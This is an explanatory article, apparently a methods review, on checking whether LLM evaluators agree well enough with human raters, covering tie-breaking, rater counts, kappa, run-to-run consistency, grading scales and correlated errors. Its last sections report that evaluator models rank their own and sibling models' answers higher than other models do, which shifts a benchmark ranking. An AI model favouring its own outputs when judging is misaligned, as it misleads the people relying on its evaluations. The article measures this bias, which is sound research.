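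The missing information can reverse a comparison of evaluators. This example adapts one from the paper's appendix:

| | Only Yes | Only No | Both | If undecided, picks | Forced-choice Yes | Yes reasonable | No reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 40% | 50% | 10% | No | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Evaluator Z | 0% | 60% | 40% | Yes | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Evaluator W | 40% | 50% | 10% | Yes | 50% | 50% | 60% |

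Evaluator Z matches the human forced-choice result exactly, so the standard test prefers it. But it never finds Yes to be the only reasonable answer, while 40% of people do. Evaluator W holds the same views as the humans and differs only in how it breaks ties. Its squared error on the response sets is 0, compared with 0.1² + 0.4² = 0.17 for Z. (The appendix puts Z's last figure at 60%, but its other numbers imply 100%. W wins either way.)

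### What the experiments found, and what they assumed

The final version of the study covered nine commercial models and 11 rating tasks, including judging the relevance, factual consistency and toxicity of text. For each task, the researchers picked the evaluator that agreed best with people by a standard measure, then checked how well it performed in a practical use, such as filtering content or estimating how much of it is toxic. Evaluators chosen from forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those chosen from response sets. In one example from the project's documentation, the standard method ranked the best evaluator, OpenAI's o3-mini, fourth.

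An August 2025 draft tested eight models as evaluators. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh by forced-choice agreement, but Mistral Small best matched people's filtering decisions. On the fluency of summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo did best on one forced-choice measure, but its estimate of the share of fluent summaries was 28 percentage points further off than the best evaluator's.

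These results have a serious limitation: the researchers had no response-set ratings from people. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume what the human response sets would have been. They did this with a sensitivity parameter, β, which is the probability that a rater who picked No would also have marked Yes as reasonable. If f is the forced-choice share of Yes, then

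share who find Yes reasonable = f + β × (1 − f)

In the worked example, 65% of raters pick No, including the 15% who found both options reasonable. So β = 15 / 65 ≈ 0.23, and the formula gives the correct value, 0.35 + 0.23 × 0.65 ≈ 0.50. The researchers could measure β for the models because they had asked them for both kinds of rating. For people, they tried a range of values based on the models' results.

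The 31% is therefore the largest loss under assumed human behavior, and nobody observed people's response sets on these tasks. The simulation also used one value of β for all the items in a task, though raters are probably more torn over sarcasm than over an obvious slur. The proof doesn't depend on these assumptions, and neither does the finding that the models broke ties very differently from one another, with β ranging from 0.1 to 0.53 on summary fluency. But how much damage forced choice does in practice depends on people's β. When it was below about 0.2 to 0.3, comparing the full forced-choice spreads worked nearly as well as using response sets.

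### Who should rate

The raters should be people whose judgment the score is supposed to represent. Programmers, for example, should judge whether a patch introduces a security flaw. In a survey cited by He and colleagues, 84% of software engineering researchers called human evaluation problematic, mainly because it takes time, money and specialized knowledge. Cheaper raters without that knowledge would label how convincing the code looks rather than whether it is secure.

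Experts have no special authority on questions such as whether a joke offends people, so a broad group of crowd workers is a better choice. The D3code dataset, for example, has offensiveness ratings from 4,309 people in 21 countries. Plank notes that raters' backgrounds influence their labels, so a crowd from one country may give a consistent answer that doesn't hold elsewhere.

Users' ratings are a poor measure of quality, even though users know best whether a response helped them. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), users' evaluations of language models reflected their expectations more than the models' performance. Three other people therefore scored a sample of the outputs. They knew the project's general aims but hadn't seen the LLM evaluator's scores or any other study data, which is a sensible precaution for any human gold standard.

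Pooling different kinds of raters is risky. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, a non-expert and a professional annotation team labeled the same 90 items and reached a kappa of only 0.17. Averaging two such sets of labels wouldn't represent either group. The paper proposes using fewer labels with criteria that raters can check, and measuring agreement between humans before scoring any evaluator against them. A study that needs both experts and users should report their labels separately.

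### How many raters per item

For factual questions with clear instructions, two raters are often enough, with an adjudicator for cases where they disagree. Questions of judgment need more raters, and how many depends on what the score measures. *Forest vs Tree*, by Pandita, Korn and colleagues, studied how to divide a fixed number of ratings between items and raters. It found that about 1,000 ratings can be enough to compare two models if each item has more than ten raters. Majority-vote scores are best served by many items with fewer raters for each, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*.

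That work treated all ratings as independent, but in practice one rater labels many items. If a strict rater labels a batch of 20 comments, all 20 results shift together. Pandita, Welty and colleagues took this into account by resampling real ratings. They simulated one model whose answers followed the human spread and another with 30% of its answers scrambled, then looked for the smallest number of ratings that would reliably tell the two apart:

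| Dataset | What the score measures | Ratings needed | Raters per item | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, conversations rated for safety | Match with the majority label | 5,000 | 40 | 125 |
| DICES | Distance from the human spread | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Stanford toxicity, social media comments | Match with the majority label | 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 |
| Stanford toxicity | Distance from the human spread | 1,000 | 20 | 50 |

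If the batches had been ignored, 500 ratings would have looked sufficient for the third row. The table also shows that "more than ten" isn't a universal rule, since one rater per item was the most efficient choice for majority labels on the toxicity data. The ten conversations in the second row were enough to detect that much scrambling in this dataset, but they are too few for a benchmark because they can't cover the range of situations a safety test should include.

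Even ten raters give only a rough estimate for any single item. If 35% of the pool would say Yes, the share in a sample of ten will typically fall within about 30 percentage points of that figure. Averages over many items are much more precise. For a vague criterion, it is reasonable to collect ten or more ratings on a random subset and fewer on the rest, and to record which rater gave each one so that others can account for strict and lenient raters.

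### When to add "Maybe", and when 100 paired ratings are enough

The cheapest remedy is to add a third option to a yes-or-no question and tell raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. Each option then matches one set of answers a rater could find reasonable (only yes, only no, or both), so making raters pick a single option loses no information about which answers they accept. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item in this format was as useful for choosing an evaluator as three ratings per item without the third option.

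The definition of "Maybe" matters because some raters may choose it when both answers are defensible, and others when they don't know the subject. A separate "I can't judge this" option avoids mixing the two. "Tie" also needs a definition when raters compare two responses, because they may use it when the responses are equally good or when the choice depends on the reader's taste.

Another option is a tie-breaking rule, such as "mark Yes if any reasonable reading makes the comment toxic". This works well if the labels have only one use. In the worked example, the rule would give 50% Yes, the correct share for a toxicity filter. But it would also give 50% No, which hides that 80% of raters find No reasonable.

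On longer scales, it is better to let raters mark every score they could defend, because one extra option can't cover all the possible response sets (31 on a five-point scale). This may take longer when there are many options, but it may save time on yes-or-no questions because raters don't have to decide close calls.

If a dataset already contains forced choices, it may not be necessary to rate every item again. The researchers suggest collecting both kinds of rating on a small sample to estimate how raters break ties. In their experiments, about 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as knowing the tie-breaking pattern exactly. In the worked example, about 65 of 100 raters would pick No, and 15 of those would also mark Yes as reasonable, giving an estimate of β of 0.23 with a 95% margin of about ±0.10. The share who find Yes reasonable would then be between roughly 43% and 57%.

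That is precise enough to show that 35% is too low, but not to decide whether the item passes a cutoff of 50%. The 100 ratings should come from the same kinds of raters and items as the rest, use the same instructions and include plenty of contested cases. If the tie-breaking pattern varies between groups of raters or types of item, each group or type needs its own sample. The experiments couldn't test this because they simulated the human ratings with a single pattern for each task.

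If researchers can't collect new ratings, they can at least compare the distribution of raters' forced choices with the evaluator's distribution, instead of comparing majority labels. They can also repeat the analysis with several values of β. If the same evaluator ranks first each time, the missing response sets probably don't affect which evaluator to choose.

### When the human labels are worse than the model's

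An evaluator can have low agreement with human raters because the raters are wrong. In the astronomy pilot, every model agreed with the professional team slightly more than the non-expert did. If the professionals' labels are more accurate, using the non-expert's labels as the gold standard would have counted some of the models' correct labels as errors. But the models' agreement with the professionals was also low. The two strongest models gave identical labels on 67 of the 90 items, but this doesn't show that those labels were correct, because models can share the same mistakes.

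The best test is a blind expert review of the items on which the evaluator and the human label differ, like the review for answer keys. The experts can choose either label or say that both are defensible. Suppose people and an evaluator each grade 1,000 answers as correct or incorrect and differ on 100. The experts side with the evaluator on 55, side with the people on 25, and accept both labels on 20. The human labels then contain 30 more errors than the evaluator's, but a standard report would show 90% agreement and count all 100 differences as evaluator errors.

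The other 900 answers can't change that difference of 30, because the two labels match on each of them and so are both right or both wrong. Any errors among these answers still add to each set's total, so the experts should review a random sample of them as well.

Some simpler checks can reveal bad labels before researchers compare them with a model's. Researchers can mix in items with known answers, ask raters to relabel a few items a week later, and compare labels from the start and end of a long session. A rater who often contradicts earlier labels is either careless or torn between two reasonable answers, and a response-set rating of the same items will show which.

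Rater error matters more for some uses of labels than for others. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, random errors had little effect on the ranking of evaluators, since all the evaluators were scored against the same flawed labels. Errors biased toward one answer distorted estimates of how common a property was. For example, if tired raters tend to click "not toxic", the labels may still identify the best evaluator but understate the amount of toxic content.

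## Testing whether an evaluator agrees well enough with people

Researchers who have sound human labels can test an evaluator on the task they will use it for, which is much better than relying on an agreement rate published for another benchmark.

### The procedure

1. Sample responses from every model that the evaluator will rank, covering each kind of question in the benchmark.
2. Have at least two people grade each response independently. Give them the same instructions as the evaluator, and don't show them its grades.
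3. Using one measure, compute how well each person agrees with the evaluator and how well the people agree with each other.
4. Count false acceptances and false rejections separately for each model.
5. Run the evaluator at least three times on the same responses to see how often its grades change.
6. If the prompt changed along the way, test the final version on new responses.

The calibration set is the set of responses graded by both people and the evaluator. It has to include responses from every model being evaluated, because an evaluator can be lenient with one model and strict with another.

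The evaluator's agreement with people also has to be measured in the same way as people's agreement with each other. Suppose three people and an evaluator each grade 90% of responses correctly on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. Any two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. The majority vote of the three people is right 97.2% of the time, so the evaluator agrees with it on about 88% of responses. Comparing this 88% with the 82% agreement between individual people would make the evaluator look better than a person, although they are equally accurate.

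A comparison can also make an evaluator look too weak relative to people. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) compared people and language models with the majority human vote on MT-Bench. People matched the majority 82.7% of the time and the best evaluator 71.9%, probably partly because each person's own vote counts toward the majority. On a measure that compares individual raters, people scored 0.478 with each other and 0.426 with the same evaluator, a much smaller gap.

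Estimating an evaluator's error rates takes more labels than estimating its overall agreement with people. If an evaluator accepts 5 of the 20 wrong answers in a sample, its measured false acceptance rate is 25%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 47%. If it accepts 50 of 200, the range narrows to about 19% to 31%. The precision depends on the number of wrong answers in the sample, so testing the evaluator on a strong model's answers takes a larger sample than testing it on a weak model's.

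### Agreement on preference and on correctness

Norman and colleagues ran most of this procedure on 21 evaluators from nine providers in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgments. They used three benchmarks of paired responses. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons labeled by human preference, JudgeBench has 350 labeled for objective correctness, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected response. These are the kappas of seven of the evaluators:

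| Evaluator | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.745 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 | 0.715 | 0.834 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.616 |

By the usual conventions, Claude Opus 4.6 is a mediocre evaluator on MT-Bench and an excellent one on JudgeBench. Much of the difference probably comes from the labels. People often prefer different answers, and an evaluator can't agree closely with people who don't agree with each other. Haldar and Hockenmaier measured agreement of 0.478 between people on MT-Bench, close to Opus's 0.489. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because theirs covers only the 761 comparisons with at least two human ratings and uses Krippendorff's alpha, a relative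 of kappa that can handle more than two raters and count some disagreements as worse than others. JudgeBench labels don't depend on taste, so a capable evaluator can score much higher there.

Llama 3.3 70B shows that an evaluator can agree well with people's preferences and still often pick the wrong answer. On MT-Bench its kappa is only 0.024 below Opus's, and it ranks fifth of the 21 evaluators in the table. On JudgeBench it ranks 20th and picks the correct response 66% of the time, compared with 96% for Opus and 50% for chance. A developer who had tested both only on preferences would have found them almost interchangeable, and could then have used Llama to grade mathematics at little better than chance. MiniMax M2.7 ranks 17th on MT-Bench but fifth on JudgeBench.

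Agreement with preferences is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator can recognize correct answers. Likewise, an evaluator that spots every error in a proof may still disagree with people about which piece of travel writing is better. Norman and colleagues recommend testing on at least one benchmark for preferences and one for correct answers. Their JudgeBench results may understate how well some models perform, because they turned off or minimized built-in reasoning, which is likely to help most on questions with a correct answer.

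### How much of the gap is due to chance

The paper's main warning is that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every evaluator. It attributes the gap to agreement by chance, but chance can explain only part of it. If p is raw agreement and c is chance agreement, the formula for kappa gives

p − kappa = (1 − p) × c / (1 − c)

For Opus, p is 0.848. The paper puts chance agreement at about one third, since each verdict can be A, B or a tie. Kappa should then be 0.77 and the gap should be 0.152 × 0.5, or 7.6 points, but the reported gap is 35.9 points.

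The gap probably arises because the two figures cover different comparisons. Raw agreement leaves out every comparison that people called a tie. The paper doesn't state whether kappa does too, but its numbers would be consistent with kappa including ties. If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.489 implies raw agreement of about 66% on all the comparisons, the same figure that Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4 with ties included. If kappa does include ties, about 19 of the 36 points come from putting them back and 17 from correcting for chance. The split is approximate because chance agreement won't be exactly one third.

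JudgeBench shows a similar but smaller discrepancy. Gemini 3.1 Pro has higher raw agreement than Opus (0.964 against 0.956) but a lower kappa. Two evaluators that match the same labels this closely must have nearly the same chance agreement, so the one with higher raw agreement should also have the higher kappa. The reversal suggests that raw agreement leaves out some verdicts here too.

Reporting kappa is still good advice, but anyone who publishes both figures should compute them on the same responses and report how often people and the evaluator each declared a tie. An evaluator that never declares ties can score very well when ties are excluded, even though it is wrong about every pair of equally good answers.

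### Repeating the evaluation

An evaluator that grades the same response differently from one run to the next adds noise to every score. Norman and colleagues measured this for 17 evaluators by running each three to five times at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most likely output. Agreement between an evaluator's own runs, measured by alpha, averaged 0.944 on MT-Bench and 0.913 on JudgeBench, where 1 would mean identical verdicts.

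Haldar and Hockenmaier found much less consistency in three open models that ran with random sampling. The most consistent of them gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of MT-Bench comparisons. The researchers also tried two remedies on SummaC, a benchmark that asks whether a summary is consistent with its article. The last three columns give balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 50%:

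| Evaluator | Alpha between own runs, MT-Bench | One run | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.265 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled version | 0.507 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.563 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The majority of three runs slightly beat a single run for all three models, by 1.2 to 2.5 points, but cost three times as much. The paper also concludes that turning sampling off hurts accuracy, but the losses were only 0.2 to 0.7 points, within or close to the ordinary variation between runs. Turning it off therefore makes the grades reproducible with little or no loss of accuracy.

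Neither remedy helps with errors that an evaluator makes every time. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 GPT-2 responses three times each on a scale of 0 to 100. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of responses, and Qwen for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average of nine human scores were only 0.275 and 0.340, and LLaMA's scores were 23 points too high on average. The human raters agreed almost perfectly, with a mean correlation of 0.967, so unclear labels can't explain the models' low correlations.

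Qwen 3 8B is a similar case in Norman and colleagues' results. It was the most repeatable of the 17 evaluators, with an alpha of 0.992 on MT-Bench, but had one of the lowest kappas on JudgeBench. Part of its consistency came from regularly favoring responses in the same position.

Repeated runs are still worth doing because they show how small a difference the evaluator can detect. If a model's score moves by a point each time the evaluator regrades the same responses, a half-point lead over another model isn't evidence that it is better.

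### The grading scale

When grades are scores rather than verdicts, the scale also affects agreement. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models score 150 items, drawn equally from six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average model score. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if one side scores consistently higher than the other.

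| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| STS-B, similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| ToxiGen, toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| MoralChoice, moral judgments | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| SummEval, quality of summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench, quality of open-ended answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

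The paper recommends a 0–5 scale, which did best overall and on four of the six benchmarks. That is a reasonable default, but each benchmark contributed only 25 items, so some of the differences between scales may be due to chance. Raters could also use fractions on every scale, so the study didn't test whether fewer options help. The study does show that scores from different scales aren't interchangeable. On MT-Bench, the agreement between the scores Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model gave on the three scales was only 0.479.

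Agreement differs much more between rows than between scales. On three of the benchmarks it never exceeded 0.582, even though the top row suggests that the models are good substitutes for people. Pooling hides this because mixing very different tasks makes the items vary more, and agreement on the obvious differences outweighs disagreement on the subtle ones. Agreement should therefore be computed separately for each task.

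A small average error can be misleading in the same way. If nearly all responses deserve about a 4, an evaluator that gives everything a 4 will have a small average error but can't tell good responses from bad. On the 0–5 scale, the model and human averages were closer on MT-Bench (a difference of 8.5% of the range) than on STS-B (10.2%), even though agreement was far better on STS-B.

### A success and a failure

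Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, built a benchmark of facts on which published sources differ. For example, some give Mother Teresa's birth date as August 26, 1910, and others as August 27. A model earns full credit for recalling every documented answer without adding a wrong one, and partial credit for recalling only some of them. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the responses. To check it, three graduate students independently graded responses from four models. The evaluator agreed with the human grades on 90% to 93% of responses, depending on the model, with kappas from 0.815 to 0.877. It also ranked the four models in the same order:

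| Model tested | Full credit from people | Full credit from the evaluator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 44.46% | 45.84% | +1.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.40% | 41.86% | +1.46 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.75% | 38.76% | +2.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35.21% | 36.13% | +0.92 |

The evaluator was slightly lenient with every model, and most lenient with its own responses. The ranking stayed the same because the leniency differed by at most 1.1 points between models, while the closest pair was 1.5 points apart. If Claude had truly been half a point ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, the same errors would have reversed their order. The paper's reliability check also doesn't report how much the three students agreed with each other, so it can't show whether the evaluator did as well as another person would have.

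*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests a much harder kind of judgment. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set of proposals independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals on which a researcher was strongly confident and gave one proposal at least two points more than the other. An evaluator has to pick the higher-scoring proposal in each pair.

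The highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for human researchers. Most models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest on general benchmarks for AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so these results can't show which model is best.

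The human agreement figure of 77% is uncertain. The researchers took each proposal's score from a randomly chosen member of the other discussion pair, so different people might have scored the two proposals being compared. When they used only people who had scored both, agreement was 83%, but this was possible for just 50 of the 92 proposal pairs. Taking scores from the other discussion pair mattered because two people who have just reached a shared view through discussion no longer give independent evidence.

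A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. The commenter estimated that people spent about ten minutes per proposal, and said that Fable 5 wrote very little before answering and couldn't search the web. More effort might raise both figures. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. On pairs whose proposals answered the same question, the researchers found some evidence that models gave too much weight to how directly each proposal addressed it.

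The evaluators' tasks differed more than their abilities did. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded when it had a list of verified answers and detailed instructions, and only had to recognize those answers in a short response. On *TASTE*, it had neither the list nor the instructions, and it scored near chance. A model's success at matching answers is no reason to trust its judgment about which research is worth doing.

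### Testing whether an evaluator could replace a rater

Two formal tests build on the comparison with human agreement. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed the alternative annotator test, which needs at least three human raters. It works as follows:

- Leave out one rater. For each response, check whether the evaluator or the omitted rater is closer to the remaining raters.
- Compute the share of responses on which the evaluator does at least as well as the omitted rater, and the share on which the rater does at least as well as the evaluator. Responses where they do equally well count toward both shares.
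- The evaluator beats that rater if its share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the savings in time and money from using a model, so it is larger for expensive experts than for crowd workers.
- Repeat this for every rater, correcting for the number of tests. The evaluator passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose that on 100 responses the evaluator is closer on 10, the omitted rater is closer on 14, and they do equally well on 76. The evaluator then does at least as well as the rater on 86% of responses, and the rater does at least as well as the evaluator on 90%. With ε = 0.1, the evaluator has to beat 80%. It is 6 points above that, but the standard error of the difference is about 4.9 points, so the margin isn't significant and the evaluator fails. With the same proportions on 300 responses, the standard error falls to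 2.8 points and the evaluator beats this rater, at least before the correction for multiple tests. With ε = 0.2, it would also have beaten the rater on the original 100 responses.

The test's advantage is that a small sample makes it harder to pass. Its weakness is that the choice of ε can decide the outcome, so ε should be fixed before anyone sees the results. A pass also means only that the evaluator could stand in for one of these raters, which is a low bar if they are careless.

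Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, take a different approach. Three annotators and 54 models scored 1,994 responses against reference answers, giving 0, 0.5 or 1. First, a model's scores had to have a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 models passed. Correlation alone isn't enough, because an evaluator that always scores too low can still have a perfect correlation. The second step therefore used kappa, in a human-likeness test:

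z = (evaluator's average kappa with the people − average kappa between people) / standard deviation of the kappas between people

The paper calls an evaluator human-like if its z is between −1 and 1, as it was for 23 models. Another four had z above 1, so they agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. The paper calls these four super-consistent and leaves open whether they are more reliable than people or oversimplify difficult cases.

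The test is seriously flawed because it is easier to pass when the kappas between people vary more. Three raters form only three pairs, so the standard deviation comes from three numbers. If the kappas between people are 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, the standard deviation is about 0.008, and an evaluator with a kappa of 0.78 fails with z = −2.4. If they are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, the standard deviation is about 0.08, and an evaluator with a kappa of 0.72 passes. Unlike the alternative annotator test, this test also doesn't adjust for how many responses were graded.

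The benchmark's comparison of kappa scores is more informative than its labels. The annotators had an average kappa of 0.801 with each other. The best evaluator, Mixtral 8x22B, reached 0.813 with them, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.792. On the narrow task of comparing an answer with a reference, several models from 2024 and 2025 therefore agreed with trained annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

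### What counts as good enough

No single cutoff for kappa or alpha suits every task, though many papers require 0.8. People reach only 0.478 with each other on MT-Bench, so human judges would miss that cutoff too. On questions with clear answers, 0.8 may be too low if the errors all favor one model. Agreement between people is a better starting point, and how close an evaluator must come to it depends on how the grades will be used.

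An evaluator ranks two models correctly if the difference between its errors on them is smaller than the gap in their scores. Suppose an evaluator misgrades 8% of responses, and people have graded 200 responses from each model. Even if the errors cancel out for both models, the estimated difference in how leniently it grades them is uncertain by about 5.5 points either way. This sample is large enough to confirm a 10-point lead but not a 2-point one. With 2,000 human grades per model, the uncertainty would be about 1.8 points.

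For filtering individual answers, the false acceptance rate matters more than agreement, which can be high even for an evaluator that accepts everything.

Whether an evaluator is good enough also depends on the alternative. An evaluator that falls slightly short of a second expert may still be better than a tired crowd worker or string matching. On *TASTE*, however, the alternative to a 60% evaluator is a researcher, who does much better and has only a few dozen proposals to read.

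Agreement can also decline over time. Providers update hosted models, sometimes without notice, and the models under test change too. An evaluator that people checked on last year's responses may miss a newer model's subtler mistakes. Regrading a small fixed set of responses will reveal a change in the evaluator, but only human grades of the new model's responses can show whether the evaluator grades those responses well.

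### When the evaluator may be more accurate than its raters

Agreement with people can't distinguish an evaluator that is worse than they are from one that is better, except under strong assumptions. Take raters who each grade 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, so that two of them agree 82% of the time. If the evaluator's errors are independent of theirs, its agreement with one rater depends on its accuracy as follows:

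| Evaluator's accuracy | Agreement with one rater |
|---|---|
| 80% | 74% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 86% |
| 100% | 90% |

A perfect evaluator would appear to be wrong on a tenth of the responses. It would also agree with each person more often than the people agree with each other, as Han and colleagues found with their four super-consistent models. An evaluator could show this pattern because it is more accurate than the raters, or because it shares their misconceptions but doesn't make their careless slips. We can't tell which from agreement data.

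Settling the question requires evidence other than the labels. On factual tasks, researchers can include responses whose correctness a program or a reliable source has established, and compare the error rates of people and the evaluator on those. They can send disagreements on the remaining responses to experts for the blind review used to check human labels. Even if the experts usually agree with the evaluator, its grades should replace the original labels only on the responses they reviewed. The other disagreements are still unresolved, and treating the evaluator as right on all of them would assume the accuracy being tested.

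An evaluator can predict a large group's preferences better than any one member of the group does, although it can't be more accurate than the group itself, whose preferences define the standard. The leave-one-out comparison in the alternative annotator test measures this ability. An evaluator that wins this comparison is a better guide to the group than a single additional rater, provided the raters resemble the people whose preferences the score is meant to represent.

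## How evaluator bias changes benchmark rankings

An evaluator that makes many mistakes can still rank models correctly if it makes them at the same rate for every model. Let a be a model's true accuracy, t the share of its correct answers that the evaluator accepts, and f the share of its wrong answers that the evaluator accepts. The model's expected score is

s = a × t + (1 − a) × f = f + a × (t − f)

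Evaluator errors don't change the ranking if the evaluator accepts correct answers at the same rate for every model, accepts wrong answers at the same rate for every model, and accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. The errors do shift the scores and shrink the gaps between them. For example, suppose two models have true accuracies of 70% and 72%, and the evaluator accepts 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. The models score 72.5% and 74.0%, so the better model still leads, but by 1.5 points instead of 2.

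Now let the evaluator accept only 10% of the second model's wrong answers, perhaps because that model's mistakes are easier to spot:

- First model: 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 72.5%
- Second model: 0.72 × 0.95 + 0.28 × 0.10 = 71.2%

The worse model now leads by 1.3 points. Grading more answers in the same way would only measure this false lead more precisely.

Which of the evaluator's error rates matters more depends on how accurate the models are. If two models had true accuracies of 95% and 97%, they would give few wrong answers, so the better model would still lead even if the evaluator accepted none of its wrong answers instead of 20%. It would fall behind if the evaluator instead accepted 93% of its correct answers rather than 95%.

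### Shared mistakes

An evaluator's error rate can differ between the models it grades even if it has no preference for any of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three wrong options.

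The researchers then graded the models using another model's answers as the key. These keys overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the evaluator, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. Suppose the evaluator gets 80 of 100 questions right, and three models answer the same questions:

| Model | True score | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Measured score |
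|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, unrelated | 90 | 78 | 60% of 8 = 4.8 | 82.8 |
| Weaker, unrelated | 75 | 69 | 60% of 14 = 8.4 | 77.4 |
| Weakest, same family as the evaluator | 70 | 65 | 90% of 15 = 13.5 | 78.5 |

The weakest model overtakes the second because it shares more of the evaluator's mistakes. An evaluator that reads each response might catch some of these errors, but it will have trouble catching them when its own facts are wrong.

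### How much evaluators favor their own answers

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured self-preference on 620 clinical questions from practicing US physicians. Eight models answered every question, and each model then ranked all eight answers, which appeared in random order without names. For each answer, the researchers calculated

self-preference = average rank from the other seven models − rank from the model that wrote it

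A rank of 1 is best, so a positive figure means that the model ranked its own answer higher than the others did. Because everyone ranks the same answer, a model can't get a high figure just by writing good answers. On average, models placed their own answers 1.22 places higher. In the table, the two columns of average ranks are calculated from the paper's win rates and overall ranks:

| Model | Average rank from itself | Average rank from the other seven | Self-preference |
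|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

How often a model prefers its own answers is a misleading measure of bias because it also depends on how good those answers are. Opus ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other models also ranked Opus first overall. Qwen 3.8 27B preferred its own answer in only 18.8% of comparisons, yet still ranked it higher than the other models did. Comparing the rank a model gives its own answers with the average rank other models give them accounts for quality, but limits how much self-preference a top-ranked model can show. The other models already gave Opus's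 answers an average rank of 2.0, so its measured self-preference could be at most about 1 rank.

A model can score its own answers low and still rank them highly. Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other models did, but ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. It seems to have scored strictly in general.

The physicians' blinded review is incomplete, so no human standard is available yet. Even so, the ranks show that some of the self-preference is undeserved. If all eight models had ranked their own answers correctly, those ranks would average 4.5, the mean of 1 through 8. They average 3.4, so the models placed their own answers about 1.1 places too high on average, whatever the right order is. This average doesn't show which models ranked their own answers too high.

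The bias also changes the final ranking. When all eight models' rankings count, Sol is slightly ahead of Sonnet 5, with average ranks of 4.30 and 4.39. Leaving out each model's ranking of its own answers puts Sonnet 5 ahead, with average ranks of 4.5 and 4.7.

In a second test, the models ranked simulated consultations with patients, and self-preference was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

### Preference for the same family

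The medical study included two models from each company. On average, a company's two models ranked their family's answers 1.27 places higher than other companies' models did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average can't isolate family preference because it includes each model's ranking of its own answers. But if the sibling model had been neutral, averaging its ranking with the model's ranking of its own answer would have roughly halved the self-preference effect, to about 0.6 places. Together, the self-preference and family averages imply that a sibling ranked an answer more than one place higher than unrelated models did.

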